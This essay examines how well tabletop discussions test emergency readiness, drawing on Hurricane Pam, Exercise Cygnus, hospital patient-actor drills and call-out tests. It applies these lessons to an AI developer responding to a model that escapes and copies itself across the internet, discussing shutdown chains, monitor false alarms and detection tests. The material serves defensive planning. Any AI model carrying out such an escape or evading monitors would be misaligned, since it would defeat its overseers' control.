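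But a stress case can't show how often the response would fail, because it isn't drawn from a sample of ordinary incidents. It also isn't evidence about incidents that make different demands. A severe case can even leave out demands that a mild one includes. If the model has already spread across the internet when the developer's session begins, the staff never have to notice a faint early signal or decide whether to stop a test based on little evidence.

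### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

Hurricane Pam was an imaginary storm that FEMA and the state of Louisiana used in July 2004 to plan for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later.

The Hurricane Pam exercise was a planning workshop rather than a test of readiness. Over eight days in Baton Rouge, more than 300 officials worked in groups by topic, discussing what the storm would do and drafting plans for dealing with it. According to a US Senate committee's chapter on the exercise, *Hurricane Pam*, the organisers had only six weeks, so they reversed the usual order and used the exercise to create the plan.

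The scenario closely resembled Katrina. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006) compared the scenario's projections with what people knew about the hurricane by January 2006. It is testimony by the president of the contractor that ran the workshops.

| | Projected for Pam | Reported after Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
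| People in public shelters before landfall | Over 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Levees | Water came over the top | Levees broke |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes | All medical facilities in New Orleans affected |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | Over 60,000 | About 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

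A contractor has an interest in a favourable comparison, but the table also includes the errors. The largest is in the death toll, which would have been less than a tenth of the projection even if everyone missing had died. A likely reason is that far more people left in time. Beriwal credits accurate forecasts and news coverage for this, and also believes that officials acted in light of Pam's projected deaths. If so, the projection was too high partly because officials acted on it.

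The more damaging gaps were in what participants discussed. In April 2004, FEMA officials judged the proposal too expensive, and the state cut six issues from it. One was evacuation before landfall. Witnesses told the Senate that other studies and plans already covered it. Fairley (2006), a FEMA official on the steering committee, confirms in his testimony, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, that participants could comment on Louisiana's existing evacuation plan but did not try to rewrite it. The organisers left security, communications, and command and control for later workshops, which they had not held when Katrina arrived.

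Officials also knew of problems they had not solved. A 2002 study had found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. At a workshop in July 2005, a month before the storm, officials drew up a timeline for having 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. The city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and participants judged the transport planning less than 10% complete. No level of government followed through. A year earlier, the organisers had postponed a follow-up session because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel.

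The effect was visible during the flood. Rescuers used a method from the workshops, which called for boats and helicopters to leave people on the nearest high ground and a second group to collect them. Crews rescued thousands of people this way, but some of those people then waited for days, without food or water, for transport that did not come. Pam's scenario had given officials the right problem well in advance, but they lacked the money and follow-up to solve it.

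### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much closer in format to a real incident. Over three days, more than 950 people from UK government departments, the health service, local bodies and prisons took part, mostly at their usual workplaces. They phoned and emailed one another and held meetings in real time, and ministers attended simulated sessions of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In FEMA's terms, this was a functional exercise.

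The planners of Exercise Cygnus chose a scenario close to the UK's worst-case assumptions, an influenza pandemic that affected up to half of the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic, and that the country could not move enough extra resources into hospitals, social care and the handling of deaths. The warning was sound, and much of it would apply to any severe pandemic.

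However, the exercise began in the seventh week of the outbreak and concentrated on treating patients and keeping services running, so participants did not have to detect the disease, assess it or try to stop it early. The opening documents told them that the government was advising schools to stay open, a position ministers had to reconsider within weeks when Covid-19 spread in 2020. One of the eight objectives was to exercise scientific advice, including from SAGE, the government's emergency science group, but SAGE did not meet during the exercise. Participants instead received information from a simulated meeting in 2014.

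The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called it a "fundamental flaw" that Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, considered nothing beyond influenza and the scenario presented. Exercise Alice, held eight months earlier, involved the MERS coronavirus, but with only 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed quarantine, including the use of hotels, and asked about South Korea, which had quarantined some 17,000 people. A list of scenario types could show both "coronavirus" and "pandemic" as covered, but no exercise in any of the UK's four nations combined them. As a result, nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

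The Inquiry rejected the idea that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, since SARS and MERS had already shown that another coronavirus outbreak could come. The missing scenario is easy to spot afterwards, and planners in 2016 had several diseases to choose from. But they could have avoided guessing the virus by writing a scenario about a new respiratory disease with unknown features and making participants work out how it spread.

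As with Pam, people left known problems unfixed. Nobody assigned the 12 actions from Exercise Alice, and the health department did not finish two of them, a briefing paper on South Korea and a plan for quarantine. After Cygnus, a cabinet sub-committee agreed that officials should plan for pandemics with different characteristics and consider more radical ways of controlling transmission. The board that followed up the exercise included neither in its work plan and did not meet for a year from November 2018.

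The health department's account is more favourable. DHSC's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and took forward actions on each. This doesn't contradict the Inquiry, because the government may have taken actions forward without finishing them.

A better scenario would have helped far more with Cygnus than with Pam. Cygnus also shows that running an exercise more realistically does not correct a poor choice of scenario, because people who act out the wrong emergency in real time still haven't practised for the one that later happens.

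### Who takes part

The participants are also a sample, and usually one that makes an organisation look readier than it is. A standard working week covers about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so if incidents are equally likely to begin at any hour, about three-quarters begin when the day staff are off duty. Most participants in a weekday morning discussion would therefore join a real response after others had started it. Even Cygnus, despite its realism, did not run overnight. Managers also like to attend in person, although their deputies would be in charge for much of an incident lasting several days.

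Organisations that take part may be better prepared than those that don't. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services and councils, joined Cygnus. According to Public Health England, six of the eight had exercised their flu plans since 2014, and most had revised and exercised them shortly before Cygnus. Their planners also had the draft scenario from January, nine months ahead of the exercise, and some used it to run workshops.

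Leaving people out can also make scarce staff look plentiful. The organisers of Cygnus left out 34 forums, which removed most of the competition for specialists. The agency's emergency managers could support the forums that took part, but one participant noted that they would not have the capacity to do so in a real pandemic, when every forum would want them.

Contractors and outside bodies are often missing as well. Under the plans tested in Cygnus, hospitals would have moved patients into social care, but the Inquiry lists private care home providers among those who could neither learn from the exercise nor help discuss how to improve. Senior people can be absent too. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), a senator complains that FEMA's director, Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part in Pam. At the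 AI developer, the missing party might be the company that rents it the computers its models run on. Staff may say this company would cut a connection within minutes, but only the company can confirm that.

Some of this is easy to fix. The organisers can pick a past date at random from the on-call rota and invite whoever was on duty that night. They can also remove the leader from the exercise halfway through. In some of Jones's exercises, the chief information officer gets stuck in a lift, and somebody else has to make the decisions.

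### Whether language models can stand in for people

Organisers who can't gather the night shift for an exercise might use a language model in its place. Hogan and Brennen (2024) present software for this, called Snow Globe, in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. In one demonstration, a single model stood in for a whole group in a tabletop exercise about AI incidents. It finished in under a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for people. Hogan and Brennen did not compare its answers with those of human players, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the model responds as people would.

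*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did make that comparison, though for a fictional military crisis. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and gave them a confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Each team advised the US president in two rounds, choosing from 21 possible actions. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams of players in the same game.

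The models' choices overlapped with the experts' to a fair degree. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, the most capable of the three. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because with only 48 human teams a statistical test could easily miss a real difference.

The simulated conversations were much less convincing. The imaginary players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when they were told emphatically that they had to discuss the options. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". It is a serious defect in a substitute for a scenario discussion, because much of the value of a real one comes from people finding out that they disagree. Changing the players' backgrounds did not significantly change what the team chose, even when everybody on it was described as a strict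 pacifist or an aggressive sociopath.

Hogan and Brennen got a different result on personality. In their game about two fictional countries, war broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were doves and in 14 of 20 when both were hawks. But they had told the hawks to pursue their aims "even if it requires starting a war", which is close to telling them to start one. Lamparth and colleagues described their players' characters and used the model to predict what such people would do. This method is closer to what an organiser needs, because nobody knows in advance what the night engineer would decide.

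All the models in these two studies are now several generations old, and newer ones may argue more convincingly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) puts eight models through a simulated crisis over Greenland and compares their actions with records of how governments behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. The records describe real behavior, but those governments were not in the same situation as the models. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title. Since an exercise is a kind of test, a model's choices in one may not match its choices elsewhere.

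Even a model that imitated an engineer perfectly could not replace the developer's own night engineer in a scenario discussion. The developer wants to know whether that engineer has permission to stop a test and knows where the plan is, and a model's answer, however plausible, contains no information about that. Models are more useful for trying out a scenario before people see it, for instance to find gaps in the story. But if the developer relies on a model to sort alerts during real incidents, that model is part of the response and should take part in its own role.

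### Better ways to choose scenarios

Records of past incidents are a natural starting point for scenarios because they give at least a rough idea of frequency. An organisation can use its own records, including near misses, along with public databases. These sources contain only what has already happened and been reported, so rare and severe events hardly appear. A further problem for AI is that existing databases sort failures by cause and harm and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, do not record what would have been needed to respond.

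Hazard analysis can identify events that have not happened yet. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a method from aviation and other dangerous industries. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, ask how each control action could become unsafe, and work out what might cause it to. An action can be unsafe in four ways: nobody takes it, taking it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough.

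Hazard analysis of a developer's order to stop a test gives four scenarios: nobody gives the order; the shutdown wipes the logs; the order comes after the model has copied files elsewhere; or the research team restarts the test before anyone has found the escape route. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that the company could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known about them earlier. Yet the AI developers' safety frameworks that Mylius examined mention only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and no systematic method. However, hazard analysis produces long lists of scenarios without probabilities, so someone still has to choose from them.

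Mengesha and colleagues propose that planners commit in advance to three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the harm was intended, and write one scenario for each of the eight combinations. This stops them from filling the set with the kind of scenario they prefer. In a pilot on AI crises that governments might face, ratings of the demands on the response varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. The ratings were few and preliminary, but they suggest that one session on a model escaping would be weak evidence about escapes in general.

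Outside scenario writers have less reason to spare anyone's feelings. They also know less about the organisation, so an insider should check the facts but not be able to veto the plot. The choice of topics has to be independent too. Outside scientists helped to make Pam's storm realistic, but FEMA and the state had already decided what to leave out. Smaller organisations can instead use ready-made scenarios, such as the US cybersecurity agency's, which one of Hurley's interviewees recommends.

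Choosing scenarios at random prevents planners from picking a comfortable case, but the selection can only be as representative as the list it is drawn from. In the AI tabletop that Hogan and Brennen automated, players randomly draw an incident and then a series of injects. Preparing a full set of scenarios takes time, and *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) suggests using language models to draft scenarios and injects, with small, locally run models for sensitive material.

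The AI developer could write twenty scenarios from its incident records and a hazard analysis, ask an outsider to add five that the managers would rather not discuss, and draw one at random on the morning of the session. If that is too much work, the planners could keep one scenario and draw only the hour, the person who can't be reached, and the tool that has stopped working.

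## What talking through a response reveals and what it leaves untested

Even with a well-chosen scenario and the right people present, a scenario discussion produces only statements. Whether those statements reveal a fault in the response depends mostly on where the fault lies.

### Faults that people can find by talking

Discussion works best for finding faults in what people believe or have written down. Suppose a hospital's evacuation plan and a nursing home's plan both rely on the same coach company. The two planners would discover this just by describing their plans to each other. Discussion also reveals unclear authority and phone numbers that are no use at weekends, as it did in the Saturday-night example. It can also show that teams use the same word differently. A security team may call an intrusion "contained" once the intruder can't get any further, while the press office takes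 it to mean that the intruder has gone.

Legal questions also suit a meeting. Whether a company may give a customer's records to the police without a court order depends on the law and the contract, so simulating the response wouldn't change the answer. A lawyer can research the question ahead of time, but might have only an hour to do so during an emergency.

For faults like these, a discussion can even work better than a simulation. People in a live exercise may work around a problem without mentioning it. The hospital might find another coach and the patients might arrive, for example, while the two plans still conflict. In a discussion, a facilitator can pause the scenario and talk about the conflict until both planners understand it.

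Such faults matter in real emergencies. Confusion over roles was the most common problem in the emergency operations centres that Savoia and colleagues studied. The next two problems are harder to find through discussion: failure to use the Incident Command System, the standard American structure for running an emergency response (17% of statements about these centres), and difficulty in producing situation reports (14%). People can describe the command structure correctly in a meeting but fail to use it in an emergency. In a discussion, the facilitator also reads out a situation report, so participants don't have to piece one together from contradictory phone calls.

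People can also become confused about roles they have already settled. *Psychological first aid in a cross-border medical emergency drill* describes a team of four psychologists who had divided up and understood their roles before the drill. When it began, three of them started doing overlapping tasks, and they took up their own roles only after the fourth, who was evaluating the drill, prompted them. If a facilitator had asked them the day before who did what, they would probably all have answered correctly.

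### The five stages of a response

When responding to an incident, staff detect that something has happened, assess what it is, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and confirm that it worked. In a scenario discussion, the facilitator usually tells participants that something has happened. Participants then do some of the assessing and nearly all of the deciding, and everyone assumes that the last two steps go well.

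*Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* describes an exercise for the press office of South Korea's disease control agency with a typical opening, in which the first inject was a positive test for Ebola at six in the morning. That is reasonable for a press office, which doesn't diagnose patients. But the health-department tabletops in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* also typically began with one or more case reports, although their organisers wanted to examine how departments recognise an emergency. Participants know that a case report in an exercise is important, so this kind of opening doesn't test whether someone would pick it out on an ordinary day.

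Unannounced drills show how much harder it is to carry out a response than to talk through one. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 drills at emergency departments, clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. An actor with a reddened eye walked in and complained of fever and a cough. If anyone asked about contact with sick people, the actor replied, "Does a sick bird count?" and told a story about rescuing a duck. Staff were supposed to suspect bird flu, give the patient a mask and move them to a separate room.

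| Stage | What staff did | Share of drills |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Asked about symptoms | 93% |
| Detect | Asked on arrival about contact with sick or dead animals | 10% |
| Assess | Recognised a risk of bird flu | 63% |
| Carry out | Gave the patient a mask | 82% |
| Carry out | Put the patient in an isolation room | 71% |
| Carry out | Did both | 60% |
| Carry out | Clinician wore all the recommended protective equipment | 25% |

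The 63% is worse than it looks because the actor told the clinician about the duck, the main clue, even if nobody had asked about sick contacts. Staff still missed the risk in more than a third of the drills.

The result also depends on what staff expect. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 drills in New York emergency departments, in which actors with symptoms of measles or MERS said they had recently travelled. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of them. In the 2026 drills, where the patient hadn't travelled, emergency departments did so in 55%. The two sets of drills didn't cover all the same hospitals, so this doesn't prove a decline. A plausible explanation is that staff routinely asked about travel and hardly ever about birds. In a discussion that opened with "a patient has tested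 positive for bird flu", nobody would have noticed that staff rarely asked about birds.

The later stages can fail even when staff follow the plan exactly. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot that alerted clinicians when a user might be at risk of suicide. The clinicians followed the protocol for all 365 alerts, but in the second phase of the study they reached only 73 of the 172 people concerned (42%). In a discussion, the same clinicians could have recited the protocol correctly and might well have gone straight on to discussing what to say to the user.

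A discussion can also miss equipment shortages. A manager interviewed by Farahmandnia and colleagues described an exercise whose scenario required each organisation to bring certain supplies. Some didn't have the equipment or the money for it. In a discussion, they could have said they would deploy it anyway.

### Adding up the time

The length of a response is the sum of its stages:

total time = detecting + assessing + deciding + carrying out + confirming

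If staff do two things at once, only the slower one counts toward the total response time. The total matters because a discussion can mostly shorten only the time spent deciding, which may already be short. In the Saturday-night example, the model had been online for nearly five and a half hours before the first alert, and the group then took four minutes to decide, so an instant decision would hardly have helped.

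*No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* covers 50 drills at community health centres in New York. Staff isolated the patient a median of one minute after screening, and never more than five minutes after. But in about one in six drills, the patient waited more than ten minutes to be screened. Nearly all of the long delays therefore came before the point where a discussion would normally begin.

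Kyaw and colleagues timed several stages from the moment the actor walked in. The median times were 2 minutes to a mask, 11 to an isolation room and 34 to notifying the infection-control team. Even this drill relied partly on talk, since the last figure includes staff who only said they were going to notify the team.

### Multiplying the odds

A response also succeeds only if every step works. Suppose there are six steps: a monitor raises an alert, the alert reaches the on-call engineer, the engineer recognises the problem, someone with authority decides to shut the system down, the shutdown command works, and somebody checks that the system has stopped. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all six work is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

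If a discussion made the decision perfectly reliable and changed nothing else, the chance that the whole chain works would rise only to 0.95⁵, or 77%. For that chance to reach 95%, each step would have to work slightly more than 99% of the time.

The assumption of independence is sometimes close to the truth. In the 2026 drills, staff masked 82% of patients and isolated 71%. If those steps had been independent, staff would have done both for about 59% of patients, and they did both for 60%.

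In other cases, several failures share a cause, such as a power cut or the time of night. Suppose the 95% is an average. On five occasions out of six, each step works 98% of the time. On the sixth, when the network is overloaded and most people are asleep, each step works 80% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 78% of the time, slightly more often than before, because the failures are bunched together. But on the bad occasions it succeeds only 26% of the time. An organisation that tested every step only on good days would calculate a success rate of 89% and would not find out how much lower it is on bad ones.

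Shared causes of failure weaken backups even more. If there are two ways to reach the engineer and each fails 5% of the time, both fail together once in 400 attempts when the failures are independent. If both routes use the same network, and network outages account for three of those five percentage points, both fail about 3% of the time, which is about twelve times as often. In a discussion, "we'd just use the other number" sounds equally convincing in both cases.

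### What people say and what they do

Discussion covers deciding better than any other stage, but people may not make the decision they describe. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intention to do something and then checked whether they did it. Compared with the comparison groups, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) and behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

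Later reviews also found that intentions changed more than behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, cite one on physical activity in which a change of 0.45 in intentions went with a change of 0.15 in behaviour, and another on exercise and diet with changes of 0.64 and 0.41. They also describe conditions that weaken the link, including a difficult task, conflicting goals and intentions that change over time. A model incident could easily involve all of these. An engineer who intends to stop a test may be unsure how, and may also want to protect a colleague's month of work.

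These figures measure what happens when someone changes an intention, which differs slightly from whether people can predict their own behaviour, so they don't mean that people do about half of what they say.

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared real and hypothetical choices. Twenty people each received £20, which they could spend to reduce painful electric shocks to another person, whom they had met and believed they were watching on video. They had a chance of multiplying whatever they kept by up to ten. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, those who imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53, while those who faced it kept £12.52. The effect size was 2.05, which is very large for psychology. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would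 be kinder when the choice was real.

The follow-up experiment is more encouraging for scenario discussions. FeldmanHall and colleagues made the hypothetical version more detailed in stages, and the gap between hypothetical and real choices shrank each time. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the other person and felt a sample shock, and only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. Their choices did not differ significantly from the real ones. Much of the gap seems to have arisen because the short description led people to imagine so little, though the group was small and a meeting room can't reproduce an electric shock.

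A facilitator can therefore make answers more realistic by describing the downsides of a decision. When asked "Would you stop the test?", people tend to give the answer everybody knows is right. It would be better to ask, "Stopping now loses nine days of work, the head of research is on the phone asking you to wait an hour, and the last two alerts like this were false. What do you do?"

The wording of the question may matter too. Hayes, Hudek and colleagues (2020), in *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, reviewed 68 articles and listed 27 factors that might affect how well hypothetical decisions match real ones. The match tends to be better when the decision has real consequences, when the people and procedures resemble the real ones, and when people are asked what they would do rather than what somebody should do. Hayes and colleagues did not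 rate the quality of the evidence, and most of the articles came from behavioural economics. But a facilitator can easily ask the night engineer "What would you do?" rather than "What's the procedure?"

### Whether trained teams are different

Unlike the people in these experiments, emergency responders have assigned roles, written checklists, and colleagues who will notice if they do nothing. They also need to act for only a few hours, rather than keep up a fitness routine for months. These differences should narrow the gap between what they say they would do and what they do.

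Training alone doesn't close the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) reports on 274 unannounced visits to doctors by actors with classic symptoms of tuberculosis. The doctors managed 41% of the cases correctly, even though a referral, a chest X-ray or a sputum test was enough to count as correct. When researchers later gave them the same case as a hypothetical, the doctors managed it correctly 45 percentage points more often. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports an even larger gap in Delhi, where doctors ordered an X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often in the hypothetical case.

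People sometimes do better in practice than on hypothetical cases. In *What do health workers in Timor-Leste want, know and do?*, general practitioners scored 74% for appropriate treatment with real patients and 59% on hypothetical ones, although they were worse at taking a history with real patients. The hypothetical cases may have been harder, and the doctors knew someone was watching when they saw real patients.

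These doctors were all seeing patients in routine consultations, often with nobody checking their work. Airline pilots are more like an emergency team, because they rehearse rare events and must follow a set procedure. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes experiments by NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. In a Boeing 747 simulator, all 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies that unfolded as they had in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms. Geven said this was because the usual training never lets pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms.

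Surprise makes even a familiar event harder to handle. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 pilots practise recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, repeating the last exercise until they got it right. Later in the same session, each pilot faced an identical stall twice. Once, they knew it was coming. The other time, they believed they were in a study of disorientation, and the stall began while they were rating how sick they felt. They had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them.

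The evidence on pilots suggests that what a trained team says in a discussion is a fair guide to what it would do after recognising an incident, but a much poorer guide to whether it would recognise one. Participants in a discussion know that an emergency is coming and roughly when, like the pilots who were expecting the stall.

### What the meeting room leaves out

Many real responses start with somebody waking up. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* describes the grogginess that follows waking, which affects decisions, reaction time and balance. It is worst at first, particularly after waking between about three and five in the morning, and lasts from a few minutes to two hours. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which junior military officers woken early in the morning by a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than officers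 who had slept normally. But in the paper's own experiment, people woken at night did not rely more heavily on an arbitrary first number in their judgements.

Stress can make people temporarily forget what they know. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Written instructions can help. One responder to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing told Skryabina and colleagues about panicking for the first couple of minutes, then finding an action card and setting up the control room "like clockwork". The responder had taken part in an exercise only weeks before.

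Overload is hard to reproduce in a discussion. One inject in the Korean exercise was a surge of press inquiries, false rumours and stigmatising posts about Ebola. Participants had 30 minutes to present plans for dealing with it. The discussion could show whether the plans made sense, but not how many calls the office could answer in an hour.

Discussions also don't test whether staff can pick out a real alert among false alarms, because the alert in a discussion is always real. If an AI developer's monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless test runs a month, it produces 1,200 false alarms a year. If one model escapes that year and the monitor catches it, staff have to spot one true alert among about 1,200 false ones, and by then they may have stopped reading alerts carefully. Kyaw and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their drills, some of which took place in flu season,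 when clinicians had an ordinary explanation for a fever and a cough.

### Cheap tests for the gaps

An organisation can check most of this without a full simulation by adding a small practical test for each stage the discussion skipped.

| Untested point | Cheapest test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the incident among ordinary events and false alarms | Plant a realistic signal without warning, such as a patient actor or a harmless program that behaves like an escaping model | Whether anyone raises the alarm, and how long it takes |
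| People answer at night | Unannounced call-out | The share who respond, and when each is ready to work |
| Tired or startled people decide well | Ask for one decision during the night call-out | The answer, compared with one given by day |
| The team copes with overload | Send it a busy day's messages within an hour, with a few urgent ones among them | The share of urgent messages it finds in time |
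| Backups work | Restore one to a separate machine | Hours taken and data missing |
| Staff can stop a system | Timed shutdown of a harmless job | Minutes until someone confirms that it has stopped |
| A service survives a broken part | Deliberate fault in the live system | Effect on users and time to recover |

Call-outs are among the cheapest of these tests, and their results can be surprising. Lamamri, David and colleagues (2025), in *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games*, describe how a Paris hospital prepared for the 2024 Olympics by sending test alerts to its anaesthesia and intensive-care doctors through a messaging app. During the day, more than 80% responded, and the hospital could have assembled reinforcements within 30 minutes. At night, 3% responded (one or two people in a department of 44 doctors) because the doctors had put their phones on silent. The hospital's alert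 systems couldn't override silent mode, and the problem was still unsolved when the paper was written.

A drill may underestimate how many staff would turn up for a very public disaster. After a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, 132 extra staff from 16 departments came to one hospital, according to *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response*. Most departments used at least two methods of contact, usually phone calls and text messages. In half of the departments, some people came in without being called, presumably because they had heard the news. A drill is probably a better guide to an incident that nobody outside the organisation knows about, such as a model escaping on a Saturday night.

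A reply to a call-out doesn't always mean that someone is on the way. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* quotes a firefighter who pressed the button on a pager to acknowledge an emergency and went straight back to sleep. A call-out should therefore end with a small task, such as logging in and reading back a code.

Even a daytime contact test can be worth the few minutes it takes. In a trial for *An Information Directory App InHouse Call for Streamlining Communication*, hospital staff using their normal methods took an average of 79 seconds to reach a nurse, and three of the 12 who tried to reach the heart-ultrasound department gave up. In a discussion, staff would have said "we'd ring them" for both steps, which would not have revealed the delay or the failed attempts.

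Restoring a backup also tests a promise that is easy to make in a discussion. If a company has 50 terabytes of data and can copy 500 megabytes a second, a full restore takes about 28 hours, however quickly managers decide to start it. People in the meeting could calculate this only if they knew the real copying speed, which they would learn from a test restore. The test can also show that the backup is incomplete or that nobody has the password. Restoring a single file takes less work, but it doesn't show that the whole system would come back in time.

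In a timed shutdown, the clock should run until someone has checked that the job is no longer running, because some systems automatically restart stopped jobs. Engineers lose nothing by stopping a harmless job, so the test doesn't show whether they would hesitate to stop a valuable one. That hesitation is easier to explore in a discussion that describes in detail what would be lost.

Software companies also break their own systems on purpose, which they call chaos engineering. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off its servers at random. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of requests that succeed, and predict that it will hold steady. They then disable one component for a small share of users and restore it at once if the measure drops. If they don't warn the on-call staff, they also test detection. An AI developer could disconnect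 a monitoring tool for ten minutes to see whether anyone notices. These tests might cause a real outage, so teams should begin with a copy of the system and never inject a fault they can't reverse.

Patient actors do much the same for a hospital by presenting one false case to a working department, where staff handle it alongside real ones. The poor results of the 2026 drills are more believable because the conditions probably favored the facilities. The facilities had volunteered, their coordinators had received a one-page handout on bird flu beforehand, and some staff may have guessed what was happening.

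Small tests miss what happens between the steps. The Paris hospital had already run its call-outs and medium-sized exercises when it staged a night exercise with 200 imaginary casualties. Lamamri and colleagues were surprised to find that keeping track of who each patient was was harder than treating them. A drill of a single department would not have shown this, because the errors arose as patients moved through the hospital.

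An organisation can catch some of these problems by combining several small tests. The AI developer could send its on-call engineer an alert from a harmless program at three in the morning, without marking it as a test. The engineer would have to wake up, work out what the alert meant, decide whether to stop the program, stop it and confirm from a separate log that it had stopped. This would test all five stages in order and take one person perhaps an hour.

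## How discussion compares with simulation in studies and real emergencies

The case so far against relying on discussion is that it leaves out tasks such as waking up, finding a password or restoring a backup. That doesn't prove that people learn less from a discussion than from a simulation exercise, or that a discussion reveals fewer faults or predicts a real response less accurately. Researchers have often studied learning, but they have only occasionally studied fault-finding and have hardly studied prediction at all. Most of their work is on medical emergencies.

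Many of these studies use a scale that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in training, introduced in 1959. It has four levels. For the AI developer's Saturday-night discussion, they would be:

- Reaction: what participants thought of it. The on-call engineer gives the session five out of five.
- Learning: what they know or can do afterwards. The engineer passes a quiz on who may stop a test.
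- Behaviour: whether they act differently at work. When a real test goes wrong, the engineer stops it without waiting for permission.
- Results: whether things turn out better. The model is offline sooner and does less harm.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. An engineer can enjoy the session and learn nothing, or pass the quiz and still hesitate in a real incident. Prashanth and colleagues add an intermediate level, "2+", for how well people perform during the exercise, such as the share of imaginary casualties they sort correctly. This keeps performance in an exercise separate from performance at work.

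Kirkpatrick designed the scale to evaluate training, so it is a poor guide to an exercise's value as a test. A session that teaches participants nothing can still be useful if it correctly shows that the night shift can't stop a model.

### What researchers have measured

Two reviews sort their studies by Kirkpatrick's levels. Prashanth and colleagues cover 13 studies of tabletop exercises on treating mass casualties before they reach hospital. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) screened 5,488 articles for *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* and found 20 studies of full-scale exercises. The table shows how many studies measured each level, and some measured more than one.

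| Level | Tabletops (13 studies) | Full-scale exercises (20 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 10 | 7 |
| Learning | 10 | 15 |
| Behaviour | 2 | 1 |
| Results | 3 | 1 |

These are counts of the outcomes researchers measured, whether or not the results were good. For both formats, researchers usually measured what happened during an exercise or just after it, and rarely what happened in a later emergency. The "learning" rows are not quite comparable, because in 8 of the 15 full-scale studies evaluators assessed only the response system, for instance whether staff followed the protocol. That is closer to Prashanth's level 2+ than to learning.

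The only full-scale study to reach the upper levels concerned a shooting at the STEM School in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, that took place six months after an exercise. It examined how responders carried out their tasks, how long they took, and how many patients died. But a single event can't show how the same responders would have done without the exercise.

An earlier review by Skryabina and others, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), covered 86 studies from four medical databases. Straight after exercises, participants knew more about plans and procedures, felt more confident, and better understood their own and their partners' roles. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on a real response, and the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted.

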